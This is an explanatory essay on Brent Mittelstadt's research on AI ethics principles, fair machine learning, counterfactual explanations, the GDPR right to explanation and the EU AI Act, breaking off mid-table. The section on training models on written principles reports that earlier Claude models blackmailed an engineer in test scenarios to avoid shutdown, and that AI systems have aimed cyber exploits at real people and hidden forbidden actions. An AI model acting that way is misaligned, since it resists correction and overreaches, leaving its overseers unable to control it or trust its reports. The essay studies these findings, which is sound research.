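# Brent Mittelstadt on the limits of AI ethics principles and on accountable AI

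## Why does Mittelstadt think principles cannot guarantee ethical AI?

Brent Mittelstadt is a data ethicist who works on the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). His University of Oxford staff profile, *Professor Brent Mittelstadt*, lists him as Professor of Data Ethics and Policy and Director of Research at the Oxford Internet Institute. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Prof. Brent Mittelstadt* lists a second post in Germany, as co-principal investigator of a group that studies norm-setting and decision-making. He usually writes with others, most often the lawyer Sandra Wachter and the computer scientist Chris Russell, and sometimes the philosopher Luciano Floridi or the legal scholar Johann Laux. He is the sole author of his best-known paper against relying on principles.

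By the late 2010s, companies, governments and research bodies were publishing statements of principle for AI that committed their signatories to fairness, privacy, human dignity and similar values. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) counted at least 84 such initiatives. In a talk about a week after the paper came out, Mittelstadt said there were over 100 and that the paper was apparently already out of date. Many of the statements had converged on something close to the four principles of medical ethics, the best-studied branch of applied ethics. The European Commission's expert group, for example, settled on respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Mittelstadt worried that this agreement might not amount to progress, because medicine's principles work, so far as they do, because of the institutions around them, and AI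 development has few of those institutions.

### What surrounds the principles in medicine

The medical approach is called principlism. Its four principles are autonomy (respect the patient's own choices), beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm) and justice (share benefits and burdens fairly). None of them settles a hard case alone. Suppose a patient refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life. Beneficence favours giving it, but autonomy favours respecting her refusal, so the doctor has to specify what each principle requires in this case and then balance them. Few doctors reason directly from the principles when treating patients, though. Mittelstadt points out that clinicians work mostly from hospital policies and precedents, in which others have already worked out an answer.

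Doctors and patients disagree about many things, including what health is, but both want the patient to do well. The law supports this common aim with a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the other person's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, because the people a system affects, such as a defendant awaiting sentence or an applicant for insurance, may not be their customers. A company's main fiduciary duty is also to its shareholders. Parties with different aims therefore compete over how to weigh public against private interests.

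Hospitals and drug companies also face financial pressures, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops those pressures from overriding patients' interests, whereas the law on AI in 2019 was patchy and gave users no such protection. (The EU has since passed its AI Act, which sets duties according to risk but does not make developers fiduciaries.) Without a fiduciary duty, users depend on a company's concern for its reputation, which lasts only as long as the public pays attention, and on the consciences of employees, who may suffer serious personal consequences for acting on them.

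Medicine has also had a long time to learn from its failures. The American Medical Association's first code of ethics, in 1847, dealt with professional conduct and a paternalistic duty to benefit the patient. Respect for the patient's wishes came later, and some of the largest changes followed scandals. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 was a response to Nazi experiments on people. In the United States, the National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. AI developers have no comparable history. They come from many disciplines, work in large teams spread over several countries, and may never find out whom a design choice hurt. The two main computing associations, the IEEE and the ACM, have codes of ethics, but Mittelstadt finds that they are short and theoretical and offer little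 specific advice.

Much of Mittelstadt's argument also rests on the lack of proven methods for turning principles into practice. Fairness and dignity are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts, whose meaning reasonable people dispute because their moral and political views differ. Two companies can sign the same commitment to fairness and build systems that treat people quite differently. Before engineers can build anything from a principle, somebody must turn it into a norm for a particular use, and then turn that norm into a technical requirement. Each step involves a moral choice that the principle leaves open, so agreement on the principle lends no support to the final requirement.

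Methods for bringing values into design, such as value-sensitive design, existed in 2019. They mostly guide a team on whom to consult and which issues to raise. Mittelstadt wrote that they do not allow particular values to be "injected" into a system, and that it is hard to measure with them how far the finished product reflects any value. They also require time and money, and researchers had tried them mainly in universities.

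Mittelstadt also points to weaker sanctions in AI development than in medicine. A negligent doctor can lose her licence, and her patient can sue. Software engineers in most countries need no licence, and the worst the ACM or the IEEE can do is expel a member, who can go on working. Mittelstadt cites a 2018 study in which McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill found that the ACM's code had little effect on the day-to-day decisions of software professionals and students. He also cites a 2010 meta-analysis of research on unethical decisions at work, in which Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño found that merely having a code had no discernible effect. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. Neither study tested an AI company's principles, so they support his argument only indirectly. Still, it is hard to see why principles on a company's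 website would do better than the ACM's code, which at least addresses individuals who can lose their membership.

### How fairness becomes a formula

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) examines how researchers in fair machine learning turn one principle, fairness, into code. They usually define it as a number that should be equal across groups. One popular measure, "equal opportunity", compares recall, which is the share of people with a condition whom the system identifies.

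Suppose a tool screens for lung cancer in two groups, each with 100 sick patients. It finds 90 in group A and 70 in group B. An engineer told to close the gap could relabel 20 of the 90 patients found in group A as low risk. Recall would then be 70% in both groups, and the tool would be perfectly fair by that measure. But 20 more sick people would go home without a scan, and nobody in group B would be better off. Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for making groups equal by worsening results for the better-off group without improving them for the worse-off one.

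| What the engineer does | Found in A | Found in B | Gap | Sick patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| Cuts A to B's level | 70 | 70 | 0 | 60 |
| Meets in the middle | 80 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Sets a minimum of 80 for each group | 90 | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| Raises B to A's level | 90 | 90 | 0 | 20 |

Few engineers would choose the second row on purpose. The third row is closer to what their methods produce, and it still involves levelling down, because B would have reached 80 whether or not A lost ten patients. This happens because engineers habitually pick the most accurate model among those that satisfy the fairness measure.

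Suppose the tool gives each patient a probability *p* of having cancer and flags everyone above 0.5. Flagging an extra patient in group B whose *p* is 0.45 reduces the expected number of correct answers by 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. For a patient whose *p* is 0.20 the reduction is 0.60, and in general it is 1 − 2*p*. Raising B's recall to 90 percent therefore means flagging patients with lower and lower *p*, and each one reduces accuracy more than the last. Removing the flag from a patient in A whose *p* is 0.55 reduces the expected number by only 0.10. So the way to equalize recall with the least loss of accuracy is to add flags in B and remove some in A. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that this strategy is optimal for accuracy when the scores match the true probabilities. Accuracy here counts a missed cancer and an unneeded scan as equally bad mistakes.

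They also ran introductory examples from two widely used toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard income and credit datasets. In each case the disadvantaged group gained and the advantaged group lost. A developer could easily miss the loss, because the usual fairness report gives only the gap between the groups, not the rate for each. The evidence is limited to a handful of demonstrations, and the researchers had enlarged the FairLearn model so that it could tell the groups apart. The demonstrations show that levelling down happens with everyday tools, but not how often it happens in systems that hospitals or banks actually use. Earlier work by Zietlow and colleagues found a worse result in computer vision, where most fairness methods narrowed the gap but lowered average recall for every group.

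Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose a minimum acceptable rate for each group, as in the fourth row of the table. The tool must find at least 80 of group B's 100 sick patients, which causes some more false alarms. Group A's results don't change, and a gap of ten remains between the groups. Somebody still has to choose the minimum, and there is no neutral way to do it, but at least the choice is about how many sick people a screening programme may miss, which patients and doctors can debate.

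They acknowledge that their objection covers only cases where the loss to one group does nothing for the other. If a clinic can scan only 200 people, a place taken from group A may go to someone in group B, who then benefits from group A's loss.

The example is useful for the 2019 argument because the engineers had taken a side in a philosophical dispute, probably without intending to. A method that measures only the gap treats equality as the only thing of value, which Mittelstadt and colleagues call "strict egalitarianism by default". Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, would reject the second row of the table. So would sufficientarians, who care whether everyone has enough, though people in all three camps could have signed a statement in favour of fair AI.

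### Five recommendations

The 2019 paper ends with five proposals.

1. Initiatives should define how their principles are supposed to have an effect, with binding and visible accountability, documentation of models and datasets, and independent ethical audits.
2. Funders and companies should support "bottom-up" work: case studies of real commercial systems, from which the field can build precedents as medicine did.
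3. Governments should consider licensing the developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with systems for the public sector such as facial recognition for the police.
4. AI ethics should turn from the conduct of individual professionals to that of organisations, including whether a given business model is legitimate at all.
5. Everyone involved should treat ethics as a continuing process of argument, and stop expecting a technical fix to end it.

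Licensing is the boldest of these proposals. Mittelstadt calls it a "regulatory oddity" that societies license the people who provide a public service but not the people who build systems to replace them. He concedes that proposals to license computing professionals are old and have had little uptake. Licensing is also in some tension with the fourth proposal, since a licence disciplines individuals and he thinks their employers are more at fault. It might still help with employers' faults, because an engineer would have something to lose by obeying a bad order. He made a milder suggestion to the press in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Principles are no guarantee of ethical AI, says Oxford ethicist* (2019), calling for more ethicists and social scientists in development teams.

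### Is he too hard on principles, or too kind to medicine?

Elizabeth Seger published a direct reply, *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). She accepts that principles are a poor source of instructions and that companies can use them for "ethics washing", or looking responsible without changing anything. But she thinks Mittelstadt overlooks a second function of principles, which is to shape the culture of a profession. People repeat "do no harm" to medical students because it affects how they see a problem and what their colleagues will think of them, not because it tells them what to do. She writes that the medical mindset was closer to "doctor knows best" before the modern principles, and that stating a principle of autonomy helped to shift it.

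She thinks culture matters because rules do not cover every case, and because people follow rules half-heartedly when they do not believe in them. A doctor who does not respect autonomy, for example, will collect a patient's signature without making sure that the patient understands the operation. She concludes that governance needs both external rules and principles.

Seger and Mittelstadt disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, since both think principles alone are not enough. The meta-analysis he relies on gives her some support, because it found that codes work when they are part of an organisation's culture. But it does not support the idea that publishing a code creates that culture. Seger's main evidence for this idea is medicine, where the principles arrived in the same years as new legislation on research, so it is difficult to say which changed doctors' behaviour.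 If it was mostly the law, her example supports Mittelstadt's view instead.

There is also some reason to doubt that medicine is the right comparison. Mittelstadt concedes that principlism "has not been an unqualified success" there and that it cannot resolve true moral dilemmas. Clouser and Gert had argued in 1990 that the four principles amount at best to a checklist of things worth remembering. These weaknesses mostly support his argument, because if principles had mixed results with licensing boards and malpractice law behind them, we should expect less from them without that backing. The greater difficulty is that medicine is only one case. It has four features and a partly successful ethics, but we cannot tell from the comparison which of those features account for the success, or whether a field could manage with two. Other scholars have looked to public health ethics and sustainability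 for lessons. These may be closer comparisons, since AI development is an industry that sells to every other industry, while medicine is a profession built around one patient at a time.

There has been some progress on the lack of methods. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI ethics principles to practices*, set out a three-step procedure for an independent ethics board to interpret principles for military AI. Mittelstadt would presumably welcome giving this task to a body other than the developer. But he asked for methods with a record of success in commercial development, and a procedure for defence does not provide one.

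### Training models on written principles

Mittelstadt's claim about injecting values is now the most dated. Developers of language models now write down how a model should behave and train it on the text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new "constitution" for Claude in January 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, described it as an attempt to teach the chatbot how to think as well as what to do. The constitution is 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in several stages of training, as Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws*.

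Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested what such training achieves. They started from the finding that earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations, but bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15% of test runs. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

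A dataset one twenty-eighth the size of the larger one then did equally well, although it contained no such scenarios. Instead, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the model answered in line with the constitution. This training also improved the model's behaviour on a broader set of tests. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later rounds of training.

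Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) offer perhaps the most direct counterexample to Mittelstadt's 2019 claim. They trained two models, each on documents about a different written specification, then gave both identical fine-tuning (the later training that teaches a model how to respond). The models could still end up with different values.

OpenAI's results in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* are less encouraging. A model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same on realistic tests as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. OpenAI used different documents and a different model, so the two companies' findings do not strictly contradict each other, but the method is evidently not dependable yet. Kutasov and colleagues themselves say that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests do not cover. Checking the result may also become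 harder. The Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models worries that reading a model's answers and written reasoning will catch fewer problems, because more capable models do more of their thinking without putting it into words (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 2026).

This partly closes the third of Mittelstadt's gaps, the lack of methods, because a developer can now put a written value into a system and roughly measure how much of it took hold. But someone still has to decide what the value means. Mittelstadt complained in 2019 that developers were interpreting contested concepts as they saw fit, and the model now does some of that interpreting. Anthropic decides what its constitution contains, but in the advice experiment the most important step was having Claude rewrite draft answers to fit it. Without that step, the rate of bad behaviour rose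 to 19%.

A constitution for Claude does little to close the gap in professional norms, because it describes a good model and has little bearing on what makes a good developer. Training also doesn't create a fiduciary duty to users or a penalty for breaking one. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that Anthropic's researchers have worked hard to investigate the causes. If a doctor harmed someone, a medical board could also take away her licence, but in most countries nobody has that power over the people who train models.

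## What can a person be told about an automated decision?

AI developers need no licence, but companies that use AI to make decisions about people have legal duties in the EU. Many of these duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. An automated decision is one that a computer system makes wholly or mainly by itself, such as refusing a loan. After the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, researchers, journalists and government bodies reported that it would give people a "right to explanation" of such decisions. In 2017 Mittelstadt and two colleagues argued that it would not. Later that year he helped design a kind of explanation that companies could give even without such a right.

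### The dispute over a right to explanation

Article 22, the GDPR's main rule on automated decisions, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

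That list of safeguards does not include an explanation. The word appears only in Recital 71, which repeats the list and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals are not binding.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that legislators had deliberately left the right out of Article 22. The European Parliament's draft had put an explanation in the binding article. The Council, which represents the member states, suggested moving it to a recital, and the final text did so.

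Articles 13 to 15, the other possible basis, require companies to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Under Articles 13 and 14, a company must give this information around the time it collects the data. It hasn't made a decision yet, so it can explain how the system works in general, such as which data it considers, but not the reasons for a particular decision. Article 15 lets people ask at any time, including after a decision, but it uses the same wording, and Wachter and colleagues concluded that it also covers only how the system works in general. They called this a "right to be informed".

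Mittelstadt and his colleagues conceded that a court might one day read a right to explanation into the requirement for "suitable measures" in Article 22 of the GDPR. Even then, the right would apply only to decisions that were solely automated and had serious effects.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that no single provision is called a right to explanation, but that the right is not "illusory" because Articles 13 to 15 provide it. The two sides were reading the same few words but disagreed about whether information on the "logic involved" can be meaningful to a person if it leaves out her own case.

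### Telling people what would have changed the result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, started from what the person affected by a decision needs. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000. The second part of the bank's explanation is a counterfactual explanation, which states how her data would have had to differ for the system to reach another result.

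Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to serve three aims. The applicant should be able to understand the decision, and she now knows that her income counted against her. She should have grounds to contest it, which she has if the bank recorded her income wrongly. She should also know what to change to get a better result in future, so that she can decide, for example, whether to reapply after a pay rise. None of this requires her to know how the model works. They proposed that companies give such explanations on request for every automated decision, favourable or not, including those in which a human played some part.

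A counterfactual describes the model and may reveal nothing true about the world. If a system gave lower scores to people born under Capricorn, a good counterfactual would be that the applicant would have scored higher with a different birthday.

This approach has practical advantages for companies too. They can give a counterfactual without describing a model's logic. Some neural networks already had more than ten million parameters in 2017, and it is doubtful that anyone could describe their logic to a layperson. A counterfactual also reveals little about a trade secret, as long as the number a person can request is limited.

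The main alternative at the time was to approximate the model near the person's data with something simpler, such as a straight line. Wachter and colleagues showed how this can go wrong, using a score that depends on a single number. One straight-line approximation predicted that a value of −2.5 would lower the score to −10, but the actual score at that value was 91.5. The counterfactual search found that a value of 2.15 would lower the score to −10.

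### How the search works

Training a model means adjusting its internal weights until its predictions fit the training examples. To find a counterfactual, the company leaves the weights alone and adjusts the person's data instead. It looks for the altered data x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the person's actual data, a list of numbers with one for each feature, such as income or age.
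- x′ is the altered list.
- f is the trained model, so f(x′) is its prediction for the altered data.
- y′ is the target, the prediction the person would have liked.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the actual and the altered data.
- λ (lambda) is a positive number that sets how heavily a missed target counts.

The search has four steps.

1. Pick a random starting point for x′ and a value of λ.
2. Adjust x′ little by little, with the same kind of optimiser that trains neural networks, until the sum stops falling.
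3. Check whether f(x′) is close enough to y′. If it isn't, raise λ and return to step 2.
4. Repeat from other starting points and keep the best result. The others can serve as alternative explanations.

When λ is low, missing the target carries a small penalty and x′ stays close to x. Raising λ moves x′ further from x until the prediction reaches the target.

Everything then depends on what counts as close. Wachter and colleagues suggested this distance as a sensible first choice:

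d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over all features k. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much people in the dataset usually differ on it. Suppose five applicants earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £60,000. The median is £30,000, and their distances from it are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £30,000. The MAD is the median of those distances, £10,000. It would be the same if the top earner made £6 million, so one extreme case does not distort the scale.

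Suppose also that the MAD for years in the current job is 2. An applicant earns £30,000 and has been in her job for 3 years, and either of two changes would get her the loan:

| Change | Distance with MAD | Same distance with each term squared |
|---|---|---|
| Income of £45,000 | 15,000/10,000 = 1.5 | 1.5² = 2.25 |
| Income of £40,000 and 5 years in the job | 10,000/10,000 + 2/2 = 2 | 1² + 1² = 2 |

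The first change, which alters one feature, is smaller by the MAD distance. If the terms were squared, the second change, which alters two, would be smaller. Squaring makes small changes add very little to the distance and large ones add a lot, so spreading the change over many features keeps the total low. With plain absolute values, each further step in a feature adds as much as the last. The total is then usually lowest when the whole change is made to the feature that moves the prediction most per unit of distance, which gives the applicant a shorter explanation.

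### Five law students

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a dataset of law students. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and by their count 941 weights, to predict a student's first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the law school entrance test (LSAT). For five students, they asked what would have had to be different for the network to predict exactly 0, which meant average, and compared three distance measures. The table gives GPA, LSAT and race for three of the students.

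| Student (predicted score) | Actual data | Plain squared distance | Squared distance, scaled by spread | MAD distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 2 (0.54) | 3.7, 48.0, white | −1.6, 45.9, white | 3.5, 33.1, white | 3.7, 32.4, white |
| Person 3 (−0.77) | 3.3, 28.0, black | 5.3, 28.9, white | 3.4, 33.4, white | 3.3, 33.5, white |
| Person 5 (−0.57) | 2.7, 18.3, white | 8.4, 20.6, white | 2.9, 34.1, white | 2.7, 34.9, white |

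The plain squared distance gave absurd answers, including grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. It treats one grade point as equal to one LSAT point, although GPAs vary over a much smaller range, so the search changed the GPA too much. Scaling each feature by its spread kept the grades realistic. The MAD distance left the grades unchanged and produced short explanations. For example, Person 3 would have had an average score if their LSAT had been 33.5 and the data had recorded them as white.

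The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the search at first returned meaningless values for it, such as 0.3 and −1.0. The researchers therefore ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with race fixed at 1, and kept the closer result.

For both black students in the sample, the counterfactual changed their race to white. This is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race, but it does not prove illegal discrimination, because there can be lawful reasons for using a protected attribute. The counterfactuals for the three white students left race unchanged, although the same network had scored all five students. Wachter and colleagues warn that such a counterfactual does not show that race was irrelevant, because it includes only some of the facts on which a decision depends. They think large-scale statistical analysis is a better way to find systematic bias.

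Person 3's result also shows that an explanation can serve one of the three aims without serving another. "If you were white" is a strong reason to contest a decision but useless as advice.

### What critics say

The best-known critique is *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), by Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan. The method assumes, they argue, that a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do, and that the spread of the data shows how hard each change is. In the loan example above, an extra £10,000 a year and two more years in a job count as equal changes because each is one MAD, but for a nurse on a fixed pay scale the two more years are far easier. The method also assumes that the model won't change before she reapplies, and that following the advice has no side effects in the rest of her life. Several counterfactuals are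 usually true, so the lender has some power over her in choosing which one to disclose.

The 2017 paper anticipated part of this. It recommended giving people several varied counterfactuals, chosen by taking into account what the person can change. It also suggested that a lender could promise by contract to approve the loan if the applicant met the stated conditions within a certain time. That would address the problem of the model changing, but a lender has little reason to offer such a contract voluntarily. A lender also can't easily know what is feasible for each applicant without collecting more data about her.

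Another objection is that the search treats features as independent, although in life they change together. In a second experiment, on diabetes risk among women of Pima heritage, one explanation changed only the insulin level. A real change in insulin would probably come with changes in blood glucose, which was another of the model's eight inputs. Wachter and colleagues reply that accurate causal models are very hard to build and to explain to laypeople, and that independence is a reasonable assumption when someone is checking their records for errors. This is a good answer for someone contesting a decision but a weaker one for someone trying to change future results. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a career change that raises someone's income may alter other features too.

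A company could also build a model to mislead. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack and colleagues trained models that would look fair to an auditor because the search found equally demanding counterfactuals for two groups. After a tiny change to the input data, the search found much easier routes to approval for the favoured group. The attack works because the search moves in small steps and can settle on different answers from slightly different starting points. Wachter and colleagues had noticed a related weakness. Their search is mathematically almost the same as a known method of fooling image classifiers with changes too small for people to see, and they did not consider counterfactuals reliable for images. They also proposed giving outside auditors access to the decision model. These auditors could test many slightly different inputs, which an applicant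 with one letter from the bank cannot do.

None of the 2017 experiments tested whether people find counterfactuals useful. Warren, Keane and Byrne tested this in *Features of Explainability* (2022) by asking volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. Those who saw counterfactuals predicted better than those who saw no explanation, but no better than those who saw ordinary "because" explanations. They were still more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted them more. Counterfactuals therefore probably help somewhat, but how much people like them is poor evidence of how much they have understood. Predicting a simple system's decisions in a study is also quite different from contesting a bank's refusal.

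### What the Court of Justice decided

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, addressed the legal question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. She asked how the agency had reached this result. It replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that anything more was a trade secret. But the score it sent her indicated very good credit.

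An Austrian court asked what the agency had to disclose to her. The court-appointed expert thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it reached for them. This information is mainly meant to let them exercise their rights under Article 22 to give their view and contest the decision, which they cannot properly do without understanding the reasons for it. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", however complex they are, so that people can tell which of their data it used. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

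If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow a law like Austria's, which normally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

The main conclusion of the 2017 legal paper no longer holds after the judgment, because Article 15 does support a right to an explanation of a particular decision, as Selbst and Powles had maintained. The judgment also contradicts the view in the counterfactuals paper that the GDPR does not link the information people receive to their right to contest. Wachter and colleagues were still right that Recital 71 is not binding and that companies need not hand over their algorithms. The Court used the recital to interpret Article 15, which is what they had said recitals are for.

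The right still covers only the decisions described in Article 22, those that are solely automated and have serious effects. The Court had widened that category in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

The ruling favours counterfactual explanations. For profiling like that in CK's case, the Court of Justice of the EU wrote that a national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is very close to the 2017 proposal. But the ruling only permits national courts to accept such an explanation, and they still have to judge each case. The Court also wants people to know which of their data the company used, and a single counterfactual may cover only one feature out of dozens.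 A bank would therefore be safer sending a list of the data it considered along with the sentence about £45,000.

### Article 86 and the pending changes

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act provides a second right to explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems listed in the Act, including most credit-scoring and many recruitment tools. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

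Article 86 can apply even when a human makes the final decision, such as a loan officer who follows a score. This partly meets the 2017 proposal to explain decisions whether or not they are solely automated. But the article covers only harmful decisions that involve listed systems, and only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. It also does not require a counterfactual.

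It is uncertain when Article 86 of the AI Act will take effect in practice. The Council adopted amendments to the Act on 29 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). A Council compromise text postpones the duties for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*). Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, on remedies, so it is less clear whether the delay affects it.

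The GDPR's rule on automated decisions, Article 22, may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed revising it as part of a wider package, the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on solely automated decisions and make such decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, made a similar criticism and later reported, in *The Digital Omnibus*, that a draft compromise among the member states no longer contained the change.

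*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and that Parliament will probably settle its own in February 2027. Until the two agree on a text, Article 22 stays as it is. A new version could also affect the right that CK won, because Article 15 refers to Article 22 to define which decisions that right covers.

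## Who should decide which AI risks are acceptable?

A right to an explanation helps a person only after a decision has gone against her. The EU AI Act is supposed to help earlier, by making companies deal with a system's risks before they sell it. Somebody then has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the Act leaves much of that decision to the companies. Mittelstadt criticised this arrangement in two papers with Johann Laux and Sandra Wachter, both based on the Act before its final adoption. (Wachter's 2024 article on loopholes in the Act is her own work.)

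### How the Act sorts and checks systems

The Act has four levels of risk. It bans practices at the top level, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine. The next level is high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam scoring and the safety components of surgical robots. Companies may sell these if they meet a set of requirements. Chatbots and some other systems carry only transparency duties, and the Act barely regulates the rest, such as spam filters.

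The provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it and places it on the market) must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it. The system must also keep logs and be accurate, robust and secure. These requirements are very general. Article 9, for example, requires that any remaining risk be "acceptable", but sets no limit on how many good applicants a CV-sorting system may wrongly reject.

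The European Commission expects harmonised standards, which are technical standards it requests from European standards bodies (here CEN and CENELEC), to supply the detail. Following them is voluntary, but a provider that does so gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume its system meets the matching legal requirements. The presumption begins only once the Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

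Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including CV sorting, the provider does this check itself. For some other systems, an independent company called a notified body does it.

### Acceptable to whom?

In 2020 the European Commission named lack of trust as a main reason Europeans were slow to adopt AI, and it proposed the AI Act partly to create that trust. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the proposal treated "trustworthy" as if it meant "of acceptable risk" and left it mainly to developers to judge which risks were acceptable.

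They distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which the proposal treated as the same thing. Trust is roughly a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone whose intentions are uncertain, and trustworthiness is whether that person or institution deserves it. An expert's finding that a risk is acceptable does not guarantee either. In one experiment they review, by Yalcin and colleagues, US residents agreed that an algorithmic judge might be quicker and cheaper, but they trusted it less than a human judge and were less willing to take a case to it. Distrust can also be reasonable, because people whom institutions have discriminated against have grounds to doubt credentials that satisfy others.

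People can also trust a system too much. Laux and colleagues cite a finding by Bigman and colleagues that discrimination by an algorithm causes less outrage than discrimination by a person. Telling the public that a human is involved tends to raise trust, perhaps even if that human has almost no influence on the result. A provider could therefore gain trust by adding useless oversight.

There is little evidence on what makes people trust public-sector AI. Laux and colleagues searched a database and narrowed 541 papers to 71, of which only nine were empirical studies that met all their criteria. None of the nine had participants from the EU, and some of the results conflict. Kennedy and colleagues, for instance, found that people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to an expert's. Trust also varied with the task. Aoki found that people in Japan trusted a government chatbot less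 on parental support than on tax or sorting waste, although the draft Act would have classed neither parental support nor waste collection as high-risk. The Commission therefore has little reason to expect the Act to increase trust, but the evidence does not show that the Act will fail to do so.

Laux and colleagues' argument about participation does not depend on those studies. They point to a principle from political theory that knowing more about a risk does not entitle someone to more say over whether other people should bear it. This is a reply to a tradition in risk regulation, which they associate with the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that holds that ordinary people weigh costs and benefits badly and that experts should decide for them. They also noticed that the draft Act defined roles for providers, users and distributors but not for the people a system makes decisions about.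 The final Act partly corrects this with the right to an explanation in Article 86.

Laux and colleagues do not expect the public to inspect models. A layperson can still judge whether a developer is willing to submit to outside review, and can rely on independent bodies to check the system. But notified bodies charge fees, and under the proposal a developer could apparently choose which one to hire, so a lenient body might get more repeat business. Laux and colleagues also want checks to continue after a system is on the market, because its trustworthiness depends on how an institution uses it over time.

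More openness can reduce trust. When the UK began publishing detailed annual reports on animal experiments, public mistrust of scientists seemed to grow. Laux and colleagues don't count this against transparency, because they want people's trust to be well placed, and sometimes people should trust less.

A defender of the Act could fairly reply that "trustworthy" is only a slogan and that the law is really meant to make systems safe. But someone would still have to decide how safe they need to be.

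### Can a standards committee define fairness?

In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) doubt that the standards will set the thresholds if the Act does not. They call a question a "hard normative question" if answering it requires choosing between interpretations of a contested concept such as fairness, or between people's competing interests. An example is how much less often a system may shortlist women than men. They describe three ways a standards body could deal with such a question.

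| Pathway | What the standard contains | Who decides in practice |
|---|---|---|
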